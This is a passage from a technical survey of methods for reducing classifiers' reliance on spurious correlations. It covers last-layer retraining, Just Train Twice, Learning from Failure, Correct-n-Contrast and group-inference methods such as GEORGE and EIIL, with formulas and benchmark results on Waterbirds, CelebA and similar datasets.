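Here *C* is the number of classes, Σ<sub>W</sub> and Σ<sub>B</sub> are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, † marks a pseudo-inverse, and tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The measure goes to zero as the classes collapse. For a ResNet-50, they used the 100,352 values in the last feature maps, so storing both matrices would take 150 GiB of memory. They instead estimated the trace from products with a few random vectors, which needed about 2.3 MiB.

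The hypothesis failed at each step. On all four benchmarks, the measure dropped in the first few epochs and then levelled off, and it did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other. The retrained layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of training steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out set also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

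Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining works when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. In each set, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data at each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out examples. On Waterbirds, they compared ERM on 80% of the data, followed by retraining on the other 20%, with ERM on all of it.

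Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and it hurt when the ratio was lower. On CivilComments especially, retraining at a given ratio scored about the same as ERM on a training set with that ratio. The correlation between the two methods' worst-group accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and over 0.99 on CivilComments. It was weaker on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), where one of the five coefficients was 0.35.

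More balanced groups usually gave better results, but on MultiNLI worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues point to Qiao and colleagues' finding that the best weights for MultiNLI over-represent the majority groups.

Retraining on an equally skewed held-out set never clearly beat ERM when the benchmarks kept their natural proportions and classes were not balanced. Hill and colleagues therefore attribute the "free lunch" largely to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had upsampled the smaller class during ERM, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse in long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer avoids that collapse, so class-balanced retraining could recover the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM model even from a badly balanced one. On Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues attribute the gain to the more balanced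 validation set, but this doesn't explain the gain LaBonte and colleagues reported from splitting the Waterbirds data at random.

AFR fits the same explanation, since its weights make the held-out set more balanced without group labels. Hill and colleagues expect retraining methods that lack those labels to do at best about as well as DFR, which balances the set exactly. It is unclear why three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, though the particular examples selected may be the reason. It is also unclear why ERM learns core features at all when a shortcut is available.

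### When the features are not good enough

A new last layer can use only features the network has already learned, and on a small dataset many of those may come from pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random starting weights, DFR raised its worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR reached 85.0% in the same experiment.

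A very easy shortcut can also keep a network from learning the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck and used the vehicle as the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, retraining could not recover good accuracy. Retraining succeeded when 1% of the images broke the pattern, or when an easier image, such as a second digit, replaced the vehicle. When the retraining data has two shortcuts, balancing it for one can increase reliance on the other.

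Retraining the last layer may correct only part of a bias, even when useful features exist. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. On images where shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it left some reliance on the shortcut in place. The task was to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Almost half of the benign photographs showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

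| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst under ERM. A different group was worst after retraining, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. The retrained model classified more than a fifth of benign lesions without a patch as malignant. Accuracy with and without a patch still differed by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones, although the pasted patches may have been recognisable in themselves.

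DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, which removed many features that responded to patches. Some of the remaining features responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. Changing the weight on such a feature strengthens or weakens both responses together, so a new last layer can't easily separate them. Le and colleagues identified these features from activation maps, which may be inaccurate, and they studied only one medical dataset. On another, where a chest drain is the shortcut for recognising a collapsed lung, Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining often helped little. They suggest that ERM may already have weighted the features in that dataset correctly.

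## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Automatic feature reweighting uses a network's mistakes on held-out data to fit a new last layer. An older family of methods uses mistakes on the training data to train a whole second network, which can also change the features. The developer first trains a model that relies on the shortcut, treats the examples it misclassifies as probable minority examples, and gives them extra weight when training the second model. These methods need no group labels on the training set, but worst-group accuracy drops sharply if the developer also tunes hyperparameters without group labels.

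### Why early mistakes point to minority examples

A large network eventually fits every training example, so these methods rely on the mistakes it makes early in training. They assume that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. If so, a model trained only briefly or strongly regularized will misclassify mainly minority examples.

Nam, Cha and colleagues examined when this happens in *Learning from Failure* (2020). They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had the same colour. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on test images with evenly mixed colours, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on evenly mixed colours. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the misleading cue, accuracy hardly changed (99.97% against 100%). The correlation did harm only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn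 than the label. In the harmful case, the loss on majority examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples rose before falling.

Theory has begun to catch up with this observation. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed very wide networks under the condition

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c,$$

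where α is the majority groups' share of the training data and β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the spurious and core features. The factor 2α − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share. On Waterbirds it is 0.9, so the condition holds if the background is more than 1.11 times as strong a feature as the bird. Fazla and Hashemi proved that there is then an initial period in which the network's expected output is wrong on every minority example and right on every majority example. They did not establish how long the period lasts.

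LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for an ordinary two-layer network. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input is the shortcut. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero, so the correlation is more extreme than in the usual benchmarks.

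Networks do not always learn the spurious feature first, however. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built synthetic tasks in which both the spurious and the core feature consist of simple parts and progressively harder ones. Networks learned the two features at the same time, and methods that rely on a separate early phase of shortcut learning could fail completely.

### Learning from Failure

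Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains two networks side by side on the same batches. One is deliberately biased towards the shortcut. If *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability that it gives to the correct label, its loss and the gradient of that loss are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}}=p_y^{\,q}\,\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{CE}},$$

where ℓ<sub>CE</sub> = −ln *p<sub>y</sub>* is the usual cross-entropy loss and *q* is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. With *q* = 0.5, an example at *p<sub>y</sub>* = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual gradient and one at *p<sub>y</sub>* = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The network therefore learns most from examples that it already classifies well, which reinforces whatever rule it picked up first.

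The other network trains on the cross-entropy loss with a weight on each example:

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_B(x),y)}{\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_B(x),y)+\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_D(x),y)}.$$

Here *f<sub>B</sub>* is the biased network and *f<sub>D</sub>* is the one the developer will keep. If a waterbird on land has a loss of 2.0 under *f<sub>B</sub>* and 0.5 under *f<sub>D</sub>*, its weight is 0.8. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.05 under *f<sub>B</sub>* and 0.5 under *f<sub>D</sub>* has a weight of 0.09.

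On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy on evenly mixed colours from 50.3% to 74.0%. When ordinary cross-entropy replaced the biased network's special loss, accuracy fell to 49.9%, because the biased network then also learned part of the core feature. Minority examples in the biased network's training data cause the same problem. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) improved methods of this type by filtering out those examples before training the biased network.

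### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues simplified the procedure by training the two models one after the other. Just Train Twice (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a first model by ERM for *T* epochs, with strong regularization where needed.
2. Collect the error set *E*, the training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in *E* λ times and every other example once.
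4. Train the final model on the new set by ERM.

The final objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\right)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\right),$$

and λ = 1 gives ordinary ERM. The table shows worst-group accuracy when Liu and colleagues tuned every method on group-labelled validation data. The last row divides JTT's gain over ERM by group DRO's gain.

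| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Gap closed by JTT | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |

The four percentages in the last row average 75%, which is the share of the gap Liu and colleagues report that JTT closes. JTT's average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 1.5 points (CivilComments) to 7.6 points (CelebA).

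The CivilComments result is weak evidence about shortcuts. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. Since they are 11.3% of the training data, they made up about 96% of the error set, so the first model had evidently labelled nearly everything non-toxic. With λ = 6, the toxic share of the new training set rises to roughly 42%, so JTT came close to balancing the classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset.

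### The Waterbirds error set

The error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a recall of 87.5%. Its precision was 19.1%, so the whole set had about 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each of the other groups was, so the makeup of the rest of the set can be calculated. The tuned settings were *T* = 60 and λ = 100.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | After upweighting | Share before | Share after |
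|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,900 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 | 22% | 48% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which the shortcut would classify correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and the first model tends to predict "landbird".

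These apparent false alarms are useful. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water and 2% of the birds on land are waterbirds. After upweighting, the figures are 68% and 56%, so the background carries little information about the label. If the error set had left out the waterbirds on water, only 13% of the birds on water would be waterbirds, and water would become a misleading cue for landbirds. When Liu and colleagues removed those images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

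Upweighting only the two minority groups, using the true group labels, gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT on both. On CelebA, these groups include the many women who are not blond, so upweighting them does little for the rare blond class.

The number of images from each group in the error set appears to matter more than which images they are. Swapping every image for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Accuracy dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the majority images in the error set with random majority images, but this result is also consistent with the importance of group proportions. The replacements came from both majority groups together, where landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on water by more than three to one, so the swap removed most of the extra waterbirds.

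On MultiNLI, where JTT closed the smallest share of the gap, the error set was much less selective. It contained 67.1% of the neutral pairs with a negation, but those pairs made up only 2.2% of the set. These figures imply an error set of roughly 60,000 examples, or 29% of the training data. Most of those examples were presumably just difficult sentence pairs.

### Why chasing the highest losses gains less

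A developer could skip the first model and upweight whichever examples currently have the highest loss. The standard form of this idea minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of the training examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\right),\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

The limit on each *q<sub>i</sub>* forces the weight to spread over at least α*n* examples. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the objective is at least as high as every group's loss, so lowering it limits the worst-group loss without group labels. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) made CVaR DRO practical on large datasets by applying the same rule within each batch. With α = 0.2 and a batch of 64 images, the network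 learns from the 13 or so images with the highest losses.

However, the guarantee covers every subset of that size, and most of these subsets are unrelated to the shortcut. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. Only the CelebA result was more than four points above ERM, and average accuracy on CelebA was 13 points lower than ERM's.

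Liu and colleagues tracked which examples were upweighted. On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, which selected 959 images, so the 56 waterbirds on land would make up less than 6% of the selection even if it included all of them. At some points in training, it included only about a fifth of them. On CelebA, α matched the size of the smallest group, and the selection included 13% of the blond men, compared with 95% for JTT's error set.

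To test whether the constant reselection was to blame, they ran a version of JTT on Waterbirds that recomputed the error set from the final model's own mistakes at regular intervals:

| Error set recomputed every | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 77.1% |
| 20 epochs | 72.1% |
| 30 epochs | 86.8% |
| 50 epochs | 88.6% |

Updating the error set frequently gave results 10 to 15 points below standard JTT's 86.7%. A likely reason is that minority examples leave the error set and lose their extra weight once the model classifies them correctly, so the model can again reduce its loss by relying on the shortcut. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears critical, but their results support only the weaker claim that it should not be updated too often, since updating every 30 epochs did no harm and updating every 50 gave the best result.

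### Correct-n-Contrast

JTT changes how often the second model trains on each example. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the first model's predictions to decide which examples should have similar features. The paper shows that, within a class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is small if the groups' features lie close together and each group has enough examples.

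Their method, Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), starts from a randomly chosen example, the anchor. It then draws *M* positives, which have the anchor's label but a different first-model prediction, and *N* negatives, which have a different label but the same prediction. For a waterbird that the first model classified correctly, the positives are waterbirds it called landbirds, many of them on land. The negatives are landbirds it called waterbirds, mostly on water. If *z* is the anchor's feature vector, scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss is

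$$\ell_{\mathrm{con}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{e^{z\cdot z_m^+/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{z\cdot z_j^+/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{z\cdot z_k^-/\tau}},$$

where *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the features of positives and negatives, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take one positive, one negative and τ = 0.1. If the anchor's similarity is 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative, as it might be when features mostly encode the background, the loss is 6.0. With the similarities reversed, it is 0.002. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and ordinary cross-entropy, so the network also learns to classify.

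The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, from Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| CnC | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 68.9% (81.7%) |
| Group DRO | 89.9% (92.0%) | 88.9% (93.9%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

CnC nearly matched group DRO on the worst group without group labels on the training set. Its clearest gain over JTT was on CelebA. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 2.9 points lower here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which accounts for more than half of CnC's lead. On CivilComments, CnC did no better than JTT on the worst group and lost more than nine points of average accuracy.

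CnC depends on how it chooses pairs. When Zhang and colleagues picked positives and negatives by label alone, as standard supervised contrastive learning does, worst-group accuracy was 62.3% on Waterbirds and 61.5% on CelebA. CnC also still needs a reasonably good first model. In a test on coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues gave CnC and JTT the true colours as first-stage predictions, then randomised a quarter of them. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2% for CnC and from 78.4% to 43.6% for JTT.

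### Mislabelled examples

A wrong label produces a mistake just as a misleading background does. If a random 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, about 175 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird". A first model that relied on the background would call them landbirds, so they would all enter the error set, alongside only about 47 genuine waterbirds on land. JTT would then repeat every example in that set 100 times.

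Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, flipped labels at random and found that both LfF and JTT performed worse than standard training as the share of wrong labels rose. Cleaning the labels first does not solve the problem, because standard cleaning algorithms also look for examples that are hard to fit, and in Ahn and Yun's tests they discarded many minority examples. A first model that tolerates noise doesn't help either, because its correct predictions differ from the wrong labels, which puts those examples in the error set (*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, 2024).

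To avoid favouring mislabelled examples, Ahn and Yun ignore the label when choosing which examples to upweight. They train the first model mainly on clean majority examples, then sample each example in proportion to the entropy of the model's prediction for it, which is high when the model is uncertain. A mislabelled landbird on land still looks like a typical landbird, so the entropy is low. They then use a noise-tolerant training method to handle the wrong labels that remain. On coloured digits with 1% minority examples and 10% wrong labels, accuracy on evenly mixed colours rose from 39.2% under standard training to 91.8%.

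*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a favourable result for JTT, which scored 99.3% on coloured digits with some wrong labels, while LfF's training collapsed. However, every digit of a class had the same colour in both the training and test sets, so a model could score highly without learning the shapes.

More recent tests show the same weakness in other methods that set weights by the loss. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% for group DRO and from 88.3% to 52.9% for automatic feature reweighting. Their own method still reached 85.3%. It weights each training example by how closely its features match those of minority examples with the same label in the validation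 set, and it depends on correct class and group labels in that set.

### When to stop the first model

The first model learns little if its training stops too early, and makes few mistakes to upweight if it stops too late. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for fewer or more. On the other three benchmarks, Liu and colleagues chose one or two epochs, so a value that works on one dataset can't be assumed to work on another.

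*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) stops training the first model at a target training accuracy instead of after a set number of epochs. On Waterbirds, a target of 95% would leave about 240 mistakes, whatever the learning rate. That happens to match the number of minority images, but a developer without group labels wouldn't know to choose that target.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids early stopping. Kumar expected a fully trained network's predictions to be more fragile on the minority examples it has memorised than on examples that follow the shortcut. The test blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. It needs two predictions per image and no group labels.

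On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction changed, and trained a new network that sampled equally from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% under ERM to 80.8%. Sampling with true group labels gave 85.8%.

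False alarms probably explain part of the remaining gap. Of the 462 images that changed class, 293 came from majority groups, because those groups are so large. Based on these counts, the background still matches the bird in about 78% of the images drawn to train the new network, whereas using true group labels would lower that to 50%. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and one strength of blur, and did not run JTT or any similar method under the same conditions.

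## Inferring hidden groups and environments

Just Train Twice splits the training examples by whether a first model classified them correctly, and gives the misclassified ones a fixed extra weight. A related family of methods assigns every training example to an inferred group and then applies a group-based procedure, such as group DRO or group balancing, so they don't need group labels for the whole training set. The methods differ mainly in the signal they use to infer the groups, which may be a network's features, its early outputs, its errors, an explanation of its predictions, or a small number of true group labels.

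### Clustering the features

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) observed in *No Subclass Left Behind* that the features of an ERM network often separate the groups within a class, even though the network is trained only on class labels. Some difference in the features is expected whenever the network is more accurate on one group than on another in the same class. Its predictions depend only on the features, so it would be equally accurate on both groups if their features had the same distribution.

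Their method, GEORGE, has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the class labels.
2. Take the features just before the final layer and compress them with UMAP, a technique that reduces the number of dimensions while keeping neighbouring points close together.
3. Cluster the compressed features separately within each class.
4. Train a new network by group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

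GEORGE uses no group labels for training or tuning. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares an example's average distance *a<sub>i</sub>* to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance *b<sub>i</sub>* to the nearest other cluster:

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

Scores near 1 indicate well-separated clusters. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups with the lowest accuracy. GEORGE therefore also clusters the data more finely, keeps the small clusters that the coarser clustering missed, and filters out those that look accidental.

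On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% under ERM to 76.2%. On CelebA, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO with true labels. The next table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured each minority group. Every run met or exceeded the figures in the table.

| Group | Features | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | ERM | 19% | 91% |
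| Landbirds on water | ERM | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | ERM | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men | BiT | 93% | 68% |

Based on the CelebA figures for ERM features, the cluster would contain about 1,220 of the 1,387 blond men among roughly 8,700 images, most of them presumably of blond women, so its average loss would be a poor measure of the loss on blond men. Clustering features from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large dataset, gave a much purer group, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But ERM features worked better on the other datasets, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between the two.

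Developers can also use the clusters to detect that a model performs poorly on a hidden group. The ERM network's accuracy on its worst cluster was 76.8% on Waterbirds and 56.7% on CelebA. Both figures overstate the true worst-group accuracy by 13 to 16 points, but they are far below the average accuracies of 97.3% and 95.7%.

GEORGE sometimes found groups that nobody had labelled. On the skin-lesion data, in which many benign photographs show a coloured patch, 70% of runs split the benign images without a patch into separate clusters. In one of those clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in each of the others. ERM, GEORGE and group DRO with true labels all performed about equally well on this harder group, so finding it did not improve the classifier.

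### Distance from the class average

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, late 2025) replaces general-purpose clustering with a simple distance test. It averages the ERM features of each class, then puts an example in its class's inferred minority group if the example lies closer to another class's average than to that of its own class.

They justify the test with a simple model of the data. Let the label *y* and the spurious attribute *a* each be +1 or −1, and let them agree with probability ρ. The features are (*Ba*, *y*, noise), where *B* is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. The average for class *y* is then ((2ρ − 1)*By*, *y*, 0), and an example lies closer to its own class average when

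$$1+(2\rho-1)B^2\,ay>0.$$

Majority examples (*ay* = 1) always pass this test. Minority examples (*ay* = −1) fail it when (2ρ − 1)*B*² exceeds 1, in which case the test separates the two groups perfectly. At the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, this requires *B* to be greater than about 1.05. With a weaker spurious feature, the test finds no minority examples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that weak biases may limit the method.

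The method, neutralizing spurious features (NSF), next averages the two group means in each class to estimate what the class average would be if the groups were the same size. It learns one scale and one shift per feature that bring every example close to the balanced average for its class. A feature that responds only to the background has the same balanced average in both classes, so its best scale is zero, while a feature that separates the birds keeps its values. Finally, NSF fits a new last layer on equal numbers of majority and minority examples.

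On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% under ERM to 87.9% with the feature transformation alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone, and 91.4% with both. Worst-group accuracy reached only 74.0% when the transformation was learned using random groups instead of the inferred ones.

NSF learns the transformation from validation images without using their group labels. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining on validation data had already reached 92.6%, so NSF's result there is weak evidence that inferring groups is worthwhile. CelebA gives better evidence, since NSF reached 84.3%, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining. On CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 31.2% for ERM, 60.4% for Just Train Twice, 70.2% for NSF and 74.5% for group DRO with true labels.

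### A tree of easy and hard examples

Most methods discard the inferred groups after training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* instead builds them into the classifier, as a neural classification tree (NCT). The network starts with one output node per class and trains for one to three epochs. Each training example then moves from its node ℓ to one of two child nodes:

$$\ell\ \leftarrow\ 2\ell+d,$$

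where *d* is 0 if the network predicted the right node and 1 if it did not. If landbirds start at node 0 and waterbirds at node 1, the new nodes are easy landbirds (0), hard landbirds (1), easy waterbirds (2) and hard waterbirds (3). The network now trains to predict these four nodes, and a prediction of either 2 or 3 counts as "waterbird". A further split is possible. The procedure stops if accuracy on the worst inferred validation group falls by more than sampling error would explain.

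The paper calculates how many of the initial mistakes should come from minority groups. Suppose the first model's prediction follows the spurious attribute except with probability ε, and the majority groups make up a share ρ of the data. Then

$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{mistake})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the minority share of the error set would be 72%. On Waterbirds, the actual error set of Just Train Twice was only about 46% minority images, because the first model also misclassified many waterbirds on water.

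In the trained trees, the hard nodes captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. A user can therefore see whether the network treated a new image as a typical or an unusual member of its class.

In theory, the tree could help because easy and hard examples may need different classifiers. In an example with bell-shaped feature distributions and a spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature, any single classifier has a worst-group error at least 14.6 points higher than separate classifiers for each group would have. This comparison assumes every example reaches the right classifier, but a real tree has to choose the node from the image alone, so the benefit may be smaller.

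### Clustering early outputs

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), the signal is the network's output after one or two epochs. Yang and colleagues prove for a two-layer network that, early in training, an attribute value *s* adds to the score for class *c* an amount that grows in proportion to

$$t\,\|v_s\|^2\;\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

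where *t* is the number of training steps, ‖*v<sub>s</sub>*‖ is the strength of the feature, and *n<sub>c,s</sub>* and *n<sub>c',s</sub>* are the numbers of examples with that attribute value in class *c* and in the other class.

For Waterbirds, the fraction is (3,498 − 56)/4,795 = 0.72 for land as evidence of a landbird, and (1,057 − 184)/4,795 = 0.18 for water as evidence of a waterbird. If both backgrounds are equally strong features, a land background moves a landbird's score 0.72 units towards the correct label, and a water background moves it 0.18 units away. The gap of 0.90 between landbirds on land and landbirds on water grows with every training step. The two waterbird groups have the same gap, so each class splits in two. The proof covers only the initial phase of training, when the network behaves almost like a linear model.

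Their algorithm, SPARE, clusters the outputs within each class and chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score. It then trains the final network on batches in which the probability of drawing example *i* is

$$p_i\ \propto\ |V_i|^{-\lambda},$$

where |*V<sub>i</sub>*| is the size of the example's cluster. At λ = 1 every cluster has the same total probability, and higher values favour the small clusters. The silhouette scores determine λ, so it needs no tuning, and sampling this way does not lengthen training.

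On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues used validation group labels to choose the epoch at which to cluster. They also applied SPARE without such labels to Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They inspected the clusters after a few early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect. Accuracy on the frog minority group rose from 80.8% to 92.3%, but the percentages reported for that group are consistent with a test set of 26 images, which would make the gain three photographs.

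### Searching for a revealing partition

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, approach the problem through environments. Invariant learning looks for features Φ(*x*) that have the same relation to the label in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\ e_1\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\ e_2\right]\quad\text{for every }h.$$

Background features violate this condition if, for example, 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds in one environment and 30% in the other. Earlier methods relied on the developer to supply suitable environments. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) instead takes a fixed reference model, usually trained by ERM, and searches for the two environments in which that model violates the condition most.

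To measure the violation, EIIL borrows a penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM), an established invariant-learning method. It multiplies the model's scores by a number *w* and takes the derivative of each environment's loss at *w* = 1. A derivative of zero means that making the model slightly more or less confident would not help in that environment. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that example *i* belongs to environment 1. With two classes, EIIL adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps to maximise

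$$\left|\frac1N\sum_i q_i\,g_i\right|+\left|\frac1N\sum_i(1-q_i)\,g_i\right|,\qquad g_i=(p_i-y_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the reference model's probability of "waterbird". The term *g<sub>i</sub>* is negative when the model is right, since more confidence would lower the loss, and positive when it is wrong.

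The table works through ten invented examples with a reference model that relies mostly on the background.

| Image | Bird | Background | *p<sub>i</sub>* | Prediction | *g<sub>i</sub>* | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | landbird | land | 0.05 | right | −0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | landbird | land | 0.10 | right | −0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | landbird | land | 0.20 | right | −0.28 | 1 |
| 4 | landbird | land | 0.60 | wrong | +0.24 | 2 |
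| 5 | landbird | water | 0.90 | wrong | +1.98 | 2 |
| 6 | waterbird | water | 0.95 | right | −0.15 | 1 |
| 7 | waterbird | water | 0.90 | right | −0.22 | 1 |
| 8 | waterbird | water | 0.80 | right | −0.28 | 1 |
| 9 | waterbird | land | 0.20 | wrong | +1.11 | 2 |
| 10 | waterbird | land | 0.60 | right | −0.16 | 1 |

Splitting these images by bird or by background gives an objective of 0.19, and splitting them by whether the background matches the bird gives 0.40. The maximum, 0.48, comes from putting all the negative terms in one environment and all the positive terms in the other, which separates the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. Environment 2 then contains images 5 and 9, where the shortcut fails badly. It also contains image 4, an ordinary landbird on land that the model misclassified, but not image 10, a minority example that the model classified correctly. The split therefore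 matches the true majority and minority groups only to the extent that the reference model relies on the shortcut.

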